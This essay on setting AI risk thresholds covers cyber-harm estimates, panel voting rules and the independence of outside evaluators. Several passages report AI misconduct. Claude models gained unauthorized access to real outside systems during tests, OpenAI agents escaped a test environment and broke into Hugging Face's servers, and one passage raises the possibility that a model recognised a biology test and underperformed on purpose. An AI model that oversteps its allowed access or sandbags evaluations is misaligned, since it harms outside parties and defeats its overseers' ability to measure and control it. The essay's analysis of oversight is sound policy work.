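| Layer | An example for cyberattacks | Kind of judgment | Who is suited to make it |
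|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | At most $1 billion of extra damage a year | Value judgment | People who would bear the harm or lose the benefits, or a government that answers to them |
| Capability | A model that can take over a company's network by itself would cause more than that | Forecast | Security researchers, insurers, police |
| Test score | One success in ten attempts on a practice network reveals such a model | Measurement | Specialists in testing and statistics |

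Better experiments can improve the forecast and the measurement, but they can't settle how much harm is tolerable. Companies mostly write down capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that these stand in for risk without stating how likely or how severe the harm would be. OpenAI defines severe harm, but not how probable it must be before the company considers it unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 0% for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The probability matters because a one-in-ten chance of 5,000 deaths amounts to 500 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 0.005.

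### Calculating expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to supply such numbers. They want minimum thresholds that apply to every company and that outsiders can check. For misuse of a model, they start from a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They apply it to each type of attack with and without AI, and subtract the second figure from the first. Then they scale the difference by how the company releases the model. Their calculation for ransomware attacks on large companies goes like this:

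1. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed, at $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.
2. A model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000.
3. Of these extra attempts, 60% succeed. That makes 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion of extra harm.

The $12 billion assumes that anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. Other kinds of release multiply it by an exposure factor.

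| Release | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download and modify | 2 | $24 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $12 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million |
| Inside the company only | Almost 0 | Almost nothing |

Across all ten types of attack they consider, public access adds $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. A company that calls its access "trusted" would therefore have to show an auditor that its vetting, monitoring and security remove more than 98% of the exposure.

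The numbers are weak. Anterola and colleagues chose most of them as illustrations, including every exposure factor. They fitted the ten types of attack to an outside estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview succeeded in six runs out of ten. When they instead multiply the estimated chances of success at each phase of an attack, they get 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues also ignore the help that AI gives defenders, which makes the total too high. But they assume that AI doesn't help the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts. If those attackers also succeeded 60% of the time, that would add another $20 billion.

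A bigger problem is that the $1 billion limit doesn't single out dangerous models. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms. That $50 billion would remain even if the model could never break into a large company's network. Taken literally, the limit would also rule out public access to much weaker models. Either society already tolerates far more than $1 billion, or the estimates are much too high. SB 53's figure applies to a single incident, while the estimate here is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Somebody still has to choose a limit on harm before the method can show what follows from it.

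The choice of baseline also changes the answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers measure added risk against inconsistent baselines. By the formula above, Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion compared with a world without AI. But a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, already adds $55.9 billion. Compared with a world that has GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview adds $12 billion. A company could therefore report a figure more than 80% lower without making its model any safer.

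### A threshold of one success

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a practice network, rather than on the dollar figures. No model completed the attack before 2026. They would require stronger safeguards for any model whose success rate is distinguishable from zero, and they add higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets.

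The testers would have to fix in advance the number of runs, the software around the model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it can use. The token limit matters because models do up to 59% better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and their performance shows no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every test run could therefore succeed for an attacker who lets it use more tokens.

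Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But a single success always meets this requirement, because a model with no chance of success would never succeed. With one success in ten runs, for example, the lower end is about 0.25%. The rule's strictness therefore depends on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross the threshold 40% of the time with ten runs and 92% of the time with fifty. The choice of sample size thus partly determines how much risk the public bears.

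### Two models under different policies

Without a shared threshold, companies can treat similar capabilities differently, as happened with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed the practice attack in two of ten runs. OpenAI classed it as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards, started a programme for trusted users and published the results. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten and, according to Anterola and colleagues, also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements under that policy. Under the proposed common threshold, both models would have needed stronger safeguards.

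The comparison still holds for the two companies' current main policies, since Anthropic's has no cyber threshold. Anthropic adds cybersecurity safeguards to its models, as with Fable 5.1, but its policy doesn't specify which test result would require them.

The figures are also too rough to rank the two models with confidence. If both models' true success rate were 40%, a gap of at least four successes would appear in about 11% of such comparisons, and Mythos Preview had succeeded three times out of ten in an earlier evaluation. A stricter statistical rule, requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 5%, would have put Mythos Preview over the threshold but not GPT-5.5.

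### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues could not set a similar threshold for biological weapons. Criminals attack computers all the time, so researchers can correct a bad estimate of how often attacks succeed. Experts can also estimate how many people attempt a sophisticated biological attack each year, how often they succeed and how many people they harm, but these attacks are too rare for anyone to check the estimates against real cases.

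The tests have gaps too. Anterola and colleagues split an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. Existing tests mostly cover planning and some of the laboratory knowledge, but much less of the physical work, which seems to be the main obstacle. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the remaining stages together succeed 1% of the time. A model that made planning perfect would double the overall chance of success, but only from 0.5% to 1%.

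Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. That might reflect a real decline, random variation in a small trial, or the model recognising the test and deliberately underperforming. Only Anthropic runs these trials, so other companies can't use them as a shared standard.

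Anterola and colleagues describe a biology threshold that might eventually be used. It would apply when experts' estimates, including their uncertainty, suggest that a model roughly doubles the chance of a successful attack, mainly by helping at the stages that now hold attackers back. Until estimates for those stages exist, companies will have to rely largely on precaution. Deciding how much doubt is enough to require safeguards is another value judgment.

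### Measuring speed instead of harm

AI that automates AI research needs a different approach because it would make many other dangers arrive sooner rather than cause one particular kind of harm, and because there is no precedent from which to estimate the damage. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure how fast AI is improving.

The proposed common threshold is progress at five times the trend for at least three months. It is based on what the companies have already accepted. Anthropic's April 2026 policy referred to a doubling of the rate of progress, sustained for a year. OpenAI's framework refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several months" means three, both produce the same amount of extra progress. Doubling the rate for a year adds 12 months' worth, and moving five times as fast adds four months' worth each month, or 12 over three months. Google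 DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating".

To measure progress, they use an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the trend of 16.4 and well below five times.

The two policies aren't interchangeable. A company that kept improving at 2.7 times the trend would meet the doubling condition after a year if automation was largely responsible, but it would never reach five times the trend. The measure also lags, because the jump in a new model's score happened before that model could help with any research.

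Anterola and colleagues choose the more lenient version because a minimum is only useful if every company will accept it. In voting terms, this gives each company a veto over anything stricter than its own policy. That makes agreement easier, but the least cautious company sets the level for everyone.

### Taking the median

A panel that represents more than the companies needs a better way to choose a threshold. Suppose the twelve-member panel that chose the tests must set the threshold for the cyber test. Each member names the highest success rate they would accept in a model that anyone can use. From lowest to highest, their answers are 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40 and 50%.

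The panel could take the average, which is 20.4%. But the member who wants 50% can do better by saying 100%, which raises the average to 24.6%. If everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, the members who want 40% and 50% say 100%, the two who want 30% say 80%, and the other eight say 0%. The average is then 30%, almost ten points above the average of what they really want, and nobody can get a result they like better by changing their answer.

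The median is the middle answer. With twelve members there are two middle answers, here 15% and 20%, and a cautious panel can agree in advance to take the lower one, which sets the limit at 15%. If the last member says 100% instead of 50%, the limit stays at 15% because his answer was already above the middle. He could change it only by answering below 15%, which would move the limit further from what he wants. Similarly, a member who wants 5% could change the limit only by answering above 15%, which would raise it.

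This works when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each member has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that no member can then gain by misreporting their favourite under a median rule. He also showed that the organisers can add fixed votes without losing this property. For example, a panel could add three votes for 0% before anyone answers, which would lower the limit from 15 to 10%. This is a transparent way to be more careful about a severe hazard. By contrast, averaging 15 and 20% would bring back the incentive to exaggerate, because the member who wants 15% could say 10% and pull the result from 17.5% to 15%.

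Preferences about safety limits aren't always single-peaked. A member might want a limit of 5% but prefer no limit to one of 30%, because they think a loose limit costs money and protects nobody. That view is sensible if criminals can already get a similar model elsewhere. If enough members have preferences like this, taking the median no longer guarantees that members will answer honestly.

The median also ignores how much each member has at stake. The two people who answered 5% might run hospitals that ransomware has already shut down, yet the limit would be the same if they had answered 14%. Most people also don't know what a 15% success rate on a practice network would mean for the world. The panel would do better to vote on how much damage is tolerable and let security researchers translate that into a test score.

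### Losing every strict limit

Taking the median sets each limit separately, which can go badly wrong when there are several limits. For example, three members might each want one strict limit, each on a different hazard.

| | Biology | Cyber | Child safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Strict | Loose | Loose |
| Second member | Loose | Strict | Loose |
| Third member | Loose | Loose | Strict |
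| Majority | Loose | Loose | Loose |

Each panel member wanted a strict limit on a different hazard. Each strict limit loses by two votes to one, so the panel adopts none. Taking the median of the members' preferred limits for each hazard gives the same result.

How bad this is depends on how much each member would lose from the others' strict limits. Suppose each member values their own strict limit at 5 points and loses 2 points, from delays and blocked requests, for every other strict limit. Three strict limits would leave each member with 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 point, compared with zero for no strict limits, so all three would prefer the strict package to the result of their own votes. If each member instead lost 3 points for every other strict limit, the strict package would leave them all worse off than the majority result.

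Voting on whole packages of limits is impractical because ten hazards with five possible limits each make nearly ten million packages. The panel could instead borrow from proportional rules and let each third of its members choose one strict limit. This protects the member who cares about child safety, although she may be tempted to use the choice on another hazard if she expects a colleague to protect children anyway.

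### Who claims the right to decide

These methods all require someone with the authority to decide how much harm is tolerable. In a November 2026 report, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee assigns that decision to the government but points out that the government has little power to enforce it. Companies cooperate voluntarily with Britain's AI Security Institute, but that doesn't guarantee any action if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The ten gaps the committee lists include a lack of powers to restrict or halt a release, and without some such powers an official limit on harm would be only advisory. The committee recommends combining targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

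The government would also need forecasts that its advisers can't yet give with confidence. When the committee's chair questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November, Burnham read from a letter the institute had just sent him. In it, the institute warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and said it was "highly uncertain" how far this will go (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

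For now, companies set the thresholds in practice, though not all of them claim that they should. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They didn't propose a way for society to do it.

Surveys could help, but they would have to measure how much risk or delay people would accept in exchange for a given benefit. The Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 survey shows that Americans worry about overreliance, but not how much of it they would accept in exchange for a more useful model. Organisers of a survey on thresholds could ask how many months of delay to a medical tool would be worth a given reduction in fraud, but they could easily steer the answers by describing one side of the trade-off more vividly than the other.

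### The dispute over the yardstick

People have to agree on what to measure before they can vote on a limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and suggest measuring capability by perplexity. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would need to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

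Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing among three equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents perplexity as a way to compare developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what AI can do comes from learning to predict text. OpenAI published its results, although this helps competitors see where it stands.

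Perplexity isn't yet a shared measure. According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI took its figures on its own internal source code. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so labs would need a common sample to compare their results.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback.

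Four older OpenAI models illustrate the problem, with figures from Kaplan's article that appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Comparison | Loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, but a limit on Anthropic's capability score would stop o3 first.

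Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond. They could easily train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it weaker. They could also shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

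These are strong objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki would base the limits on loss together with other measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes someone at METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly right for setting the pace but prefers it to counting computing power, because much recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently. Loss also has an advantage over benchmarks, which can run out of hard questions.

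Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers that a limit should prevent. But a panel couldn't take the median of its members' preferred limits if one member sets a limit on loss, another on a capability score and a third on a rate of progress. It would first have to choose among these measures, which can't be ordered from strict to loose, so the majority cycles described in earlier sections could return. It could instead set a limit on each measure and require a model to stay within all of them. That would make it harder to get around the rules by deliberately doing badly on one measure, but any flawed measure could then stop a release.

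## Who decides when the results are in

After a panel has chosen its tests, set thresholds and agreed how to combine the scores, somebody still has to judge what the results mean. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet. People can read the transcripts as a testing accident or as a warning about the models. A list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back.

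Equally careful reviewers can disagree about a case like this, so a panel needs a rule for turning their judgments into a decision.

### A panel that contradicts itself

Suppose a panel must confirm before a release that the capability tests were adequate and that the safeguards hold. A statistician accepts both claims. An engineer thinks the tests were adequate but has found a way around the safeguards. A virologist trusts the safeguards but thinks the tests missed an important route to a weapon.

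| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards hold? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Virologist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel accepts each condition by two votes to one but rejects the release by the same margin, even though the conditions it accepted imply that the model is ready. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that if a panel treats all reviewers equally and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, some combinations of consistent individual opinions will produce inconsistent answers or leave a question unanswered.

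The panel therefore has to choose whether to vote on the conditions or on the conclusion, because it would release the model only if it voted on the conditions.

Voting on the conditions leaves a much better record than voting only on release. If someone breaks the safeguards a week after release, anyone can look up who accepted them and on what evidence. A vote against release is hard to check on its own, and it gives the developer nothing to fix, because most of the panel think the tests were adequate and most think the safeguards hold.

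But a panel that votes on the conditions also releases models more often. Suppose each of the three reviewers is right about each condition 80% of the time, with independent errors. When both conditions are met, the panel releases the model 80.3% of the time if it votes on the conditions and 70.5% if it votes on the conclusion. When the tests were adequate but the safeguards don't hold, it releases the model 9.3% of the time if it votes on the conditions and 6.9% if it votes on the conclusion.

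The gap can become extreme with more conditions. If five reviewers assess five conditions and each rejects a different one, every condition passes by four votes to one, although all five oppose the release.

A panel can prevent this by requiring more than a simple majority for each condition. With two conditions, if more than three-quarters of the reviewers accept each one, fewer than half can have rejected at least one, so a majority must support release. With five conditions, the panel would need more than 90% on each, which in a small group means everybody. A less demanding method is to vote on the conditions, publish the votes, and then ask each reviewer whether to release the model. If the two results conflict, the panel delays the release while the reviewers explain their votes. In the example, the engineer would have to show the others how to get around the safeguards, and that might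 well change the statistician's vote.

### How many reviewers must agree

A release's quota is the number of yes votes it requires. The table again covers three independent reviewers, each right 80% of the time, but now they judge only whether the model is safe.

| Yes votes needed | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| Two (majority) | 10.4% | 89.6% |
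| Three (unanimity) | 0.8% | 51.2% |

Unanimity stops nearly every unsafe model, but it also holds back almost half of the safe ones. Whether to require it depends on how common unsafe models are and how much worse it is to release one than to hold back a safe one. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models that reach the panel are unsafe. Compared with majority rule, unanimity stops about 10 more unsafe models and holds back about 346 more safe ones. It makes sense only if releasing an unsafe model is more than 36 times as bad as holding back a safe one, which is easily true of a possible pandemic but probably not of bad tax advice. If only 10 in 1,000 models were unsafe, releasing one would have to be almost 400 times as bad.

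As with failed tests, a panel can accept more false alarms, and so a higher quota, if a failed vote only leads to another round of testing.

Unanimity has a subtler problem, which the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described for criminal juries in 1998. A reviewer with doubts may notice that her vote makes a difference only if both of her colleagues vote yes. If they are as accurate as she is, their two yes votes outweigh her doubts. When 100 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, a model that two reviewers approve and one doubts is safe about 97% of the time. So she votes yes too, unless she thinks an unsafe release is more than 36 times as bad as a needless delay. If every reviewer reasons like this, unanimity protects people much less than the table suggests. A panel can reduce the temptation by asking reviewers to report their findings under their own names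 before anyone votes.

### When more reviewers don't help

The classic argument for adding reviewers is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority in a group of three or more is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five and 98.8% in a group of eleven.

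The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single reviewer when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. If a question is so misleading that each of eleven reviewers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers err independently. Suppose all three read the same test data, and 10% of the time a flaw in the data makes an unsafe model look safe to all of them. Each reviewer still spots an unsafe model 80% of the time, and their other misses are independent.

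| | Independent errors | Shared flaw 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model passes by majority | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe model passes by unanimity | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The shared flaw makes majority rule modestly worse but removes most of the benefit of unanimity. Adding reviewers can't push either figure below 10%, because they would all read the same data. Adding one reviewer who collects new data would help more than adding a dozen who read the existing data.

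Reviewers may share the same mistake. All four incidents that Anthropic described happened in tests built by one evaluation partner, so several people reviewing those tests would all have started from the false belief that the models were offline.

Shared funding can have a similar effect. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear across developers, and much of their money comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Evaluators who depend on the same funders may come to focus on the same hazards and favour the same methods, and so miss the same problems, even if their findings are correct.

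Evaluators and developers can also be personally close. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a disclosure by the evaluation group METR that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict of interest. Evaluators and developers with similar training and the same friends may also find the same arguments convincing, which is harder to disclose than a personal relationship.

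### Who should hold a veto

Majority voting can make a decision worse when one reviewer knows far more than the rest. Suppose a virologist is right about a biology question 95% of the time and two generalists are right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right only 81.6% of the time, so the panel would do better to let the virologist decide that question alone.

But expertise alone doesn't justify a veto over the whole release. The arithmetic on quotas suggests that the possible harm must also be irreversible and far worse than a delay. Biological weapons meet both requirements. The crisis-line director from the first section has a weaker claim to a full veto, because the developer can correct a model after the first bad conversations. A right to demand a second round of testing might suit her better, and would still be more than any of the three leading companies now gives an outsider.

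A veto also differs from a required sign-off, although both let one person block a release. A release subject to a veto goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, while one that needs a sign-off waits until the reviewer approves. The difference matters most when the reviewer hasn't been able to do the work, because under a veto the model is then released by default. This situation is common. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 for its preliminary evaluation.

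*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations have the burden of proof backwards, because they let companies continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. This criticism applies to a veto but much less to a sign-off, which makes the developer wait for a positive judgment. It still partly applies to a sign-off, since no set of tests can prove that a model is safe.

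Whoever has the power to block a release should know the hazard well, should not need the developer's goodwill to keep operating, and should not profit from blocking it, which rules out competitors. For the worst hazards, a public authority with its own specialists seems the best candidate, because it can compel a company to hand over evidence and is at least partly accountable to voters. But officials tend to get more blame for one disaster than for a hundred delayed products, so they may block releases too often. They should give written reasons for each refusal, tied to a stated condition, and a second body should review the refusal within a few weeks.

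### What companies do with outside findings

Outside evaluators currently have to rely mostly on persuasion. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how well that works. It covers 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 1,120 findings about frontier models and classes 211 as adverse findings that could be safety hazards under the developers' own frameworks.

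They then looked for public responses to 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

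A company that fixed a flaw without crediting the evaluator, or had already started on the fix, would count as not responding, so the share of warnings that companies ignored may be lower than 86%. Developers may have good reasons to keep quiet about a flaw that attackers could use. Still, an evaluator can't verify a repair that nobody announces, and a panel deciding on the next model can't tell whether the old problem is still there.

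The study compares evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It recommends borrowing formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The simplest to apply to a release gate would be a requirement that the developer state, before release, what it had done about each serious finding or why it had done nothing.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also lead a company to recheck its own work before the outsider reports anything, a benefit the study would miss. In August 2026, Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR when it found a set that its own scan of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked. The set included the fourth of the incidents described above. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. METR had not reported any findings at that point.

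### Access and evidence at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

In October, three METR researchers examined part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk from misaligned models in July was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public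 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR thus accepted the conclusion while doubting some of the main reasons for it. A panel that recorded only votes on the conclusion would have counted this as agreement with Anthropic. The reasons matter because safety that depends on a model's limited ability would be lost with a stronger model, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

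A similar split appeared two weeks later in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Both reviews came out months after July, too late to influence a release that summer.

METR's terms varied from one assignment to the next.

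| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of access to the model, among other evidence | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
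| Assessment of AI research, November | Extensive private data | Could redact anything not public, and did |

METR had its greatest access in the November assignment, but its readers got the least evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them. Readers can learn what METR concluded but can't follow much of the reasoning. Even the people who had seen everything were unsure, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

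Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluation results useful now that key companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. For a release gate, access becomes evidence only when the evaluator can choose what to examine, test a specific claim and show the people who decide enough to check the answer. Those people could be a panel with security clearance rather than the general public. The panel could read the unredacted version, which would protect the secrets while letting someone other than METR and Anthropic judge the argument.

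Deeper access is still an improvement on earlier external evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models from the outside before deployment, which tells them little about risks from a developer's internal systems and practices. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. METR ran the first one in March 2026.

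### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on people inside the company to tell them where to look. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports for the Associated Press that OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, and that the company and the researchers gave very different reasons.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It didn't give details.

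Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

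Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs to be able to enforce confidentiality, and would probably show evaluators less if it couldn't. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after working with an evaluator may become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate, particularly when they don't know which rule the three broke.

That caution can matter a lot in a vote. Suppose the three reviewers, who each recognise an unsafe model 80% of the time, keep quiet out of fear in a quarter of those cases. Each then objects to an unsafe model only 60% of the time. The chance that it passes rises from 10.4% to 35.2% under majority rule, and from 0.8% to 6.4% under unanimity. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that anything like this happened at OpenAI.

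A developer could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing with its staff and the evaluator on what employees may share. It could also require the board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who works with outside evaluators. The company could still punish a real leak, and written rules would make it easier to prove that one had occurred.

### Making evaluators less dependent

Evaluators depend on developers for access even when developers don't pay them. METR's agreement for evaluating Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but Anthropic controlled how long METR could test the model. An evaluator that is too critical might not get access to the next model.

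Developers have started to offer more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing access, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Gyges still thinks METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is the stronger one, since more hiring can fix a staff shortage. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, which a bank can't do with its government supervisor.

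Licensing would let a public body set minimum standards for evaluators and remove those who repeatedly miss problems or hide conflicts of interest. The body should be public because developers would still influence who judges them if the industry's planned standards authority certified evaluators. But strict requirements could shut out small organisations that understand a neglected language or community.

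**Random assignment** would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Evaluators would have less reason to be lenient, since leniency wouldn't bring repeat business. But a cyber specialist is a poor choice for a biology review, so the draw would have to be among evaluators qualified for each hazard, and few organisations are qualified.

Under **pooled fees**, developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and an independent administrator would pay the evaluators. This would break the link between a particular verdict and a particular payment. It wouldn't help with access, and the industry could still lobby for a smaller fund.

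Evidence from environmental auditing is encouraging. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them fixed fees from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than pollution readings, because two evaluators may reasonably interpret the same transcript differently.

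Giving evaluators the right to publish would be the easiest remedy to introduce, because it requires only a contract. Current terms are often weak. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an arrangement that let evaluators publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. A better contract would give the developer a fixed time to remove specific secrets, forbid it from removing conclusions, and send disputed passages to a neutral referee. The evaluator could also give the unredacted report to whoever decides on the release.

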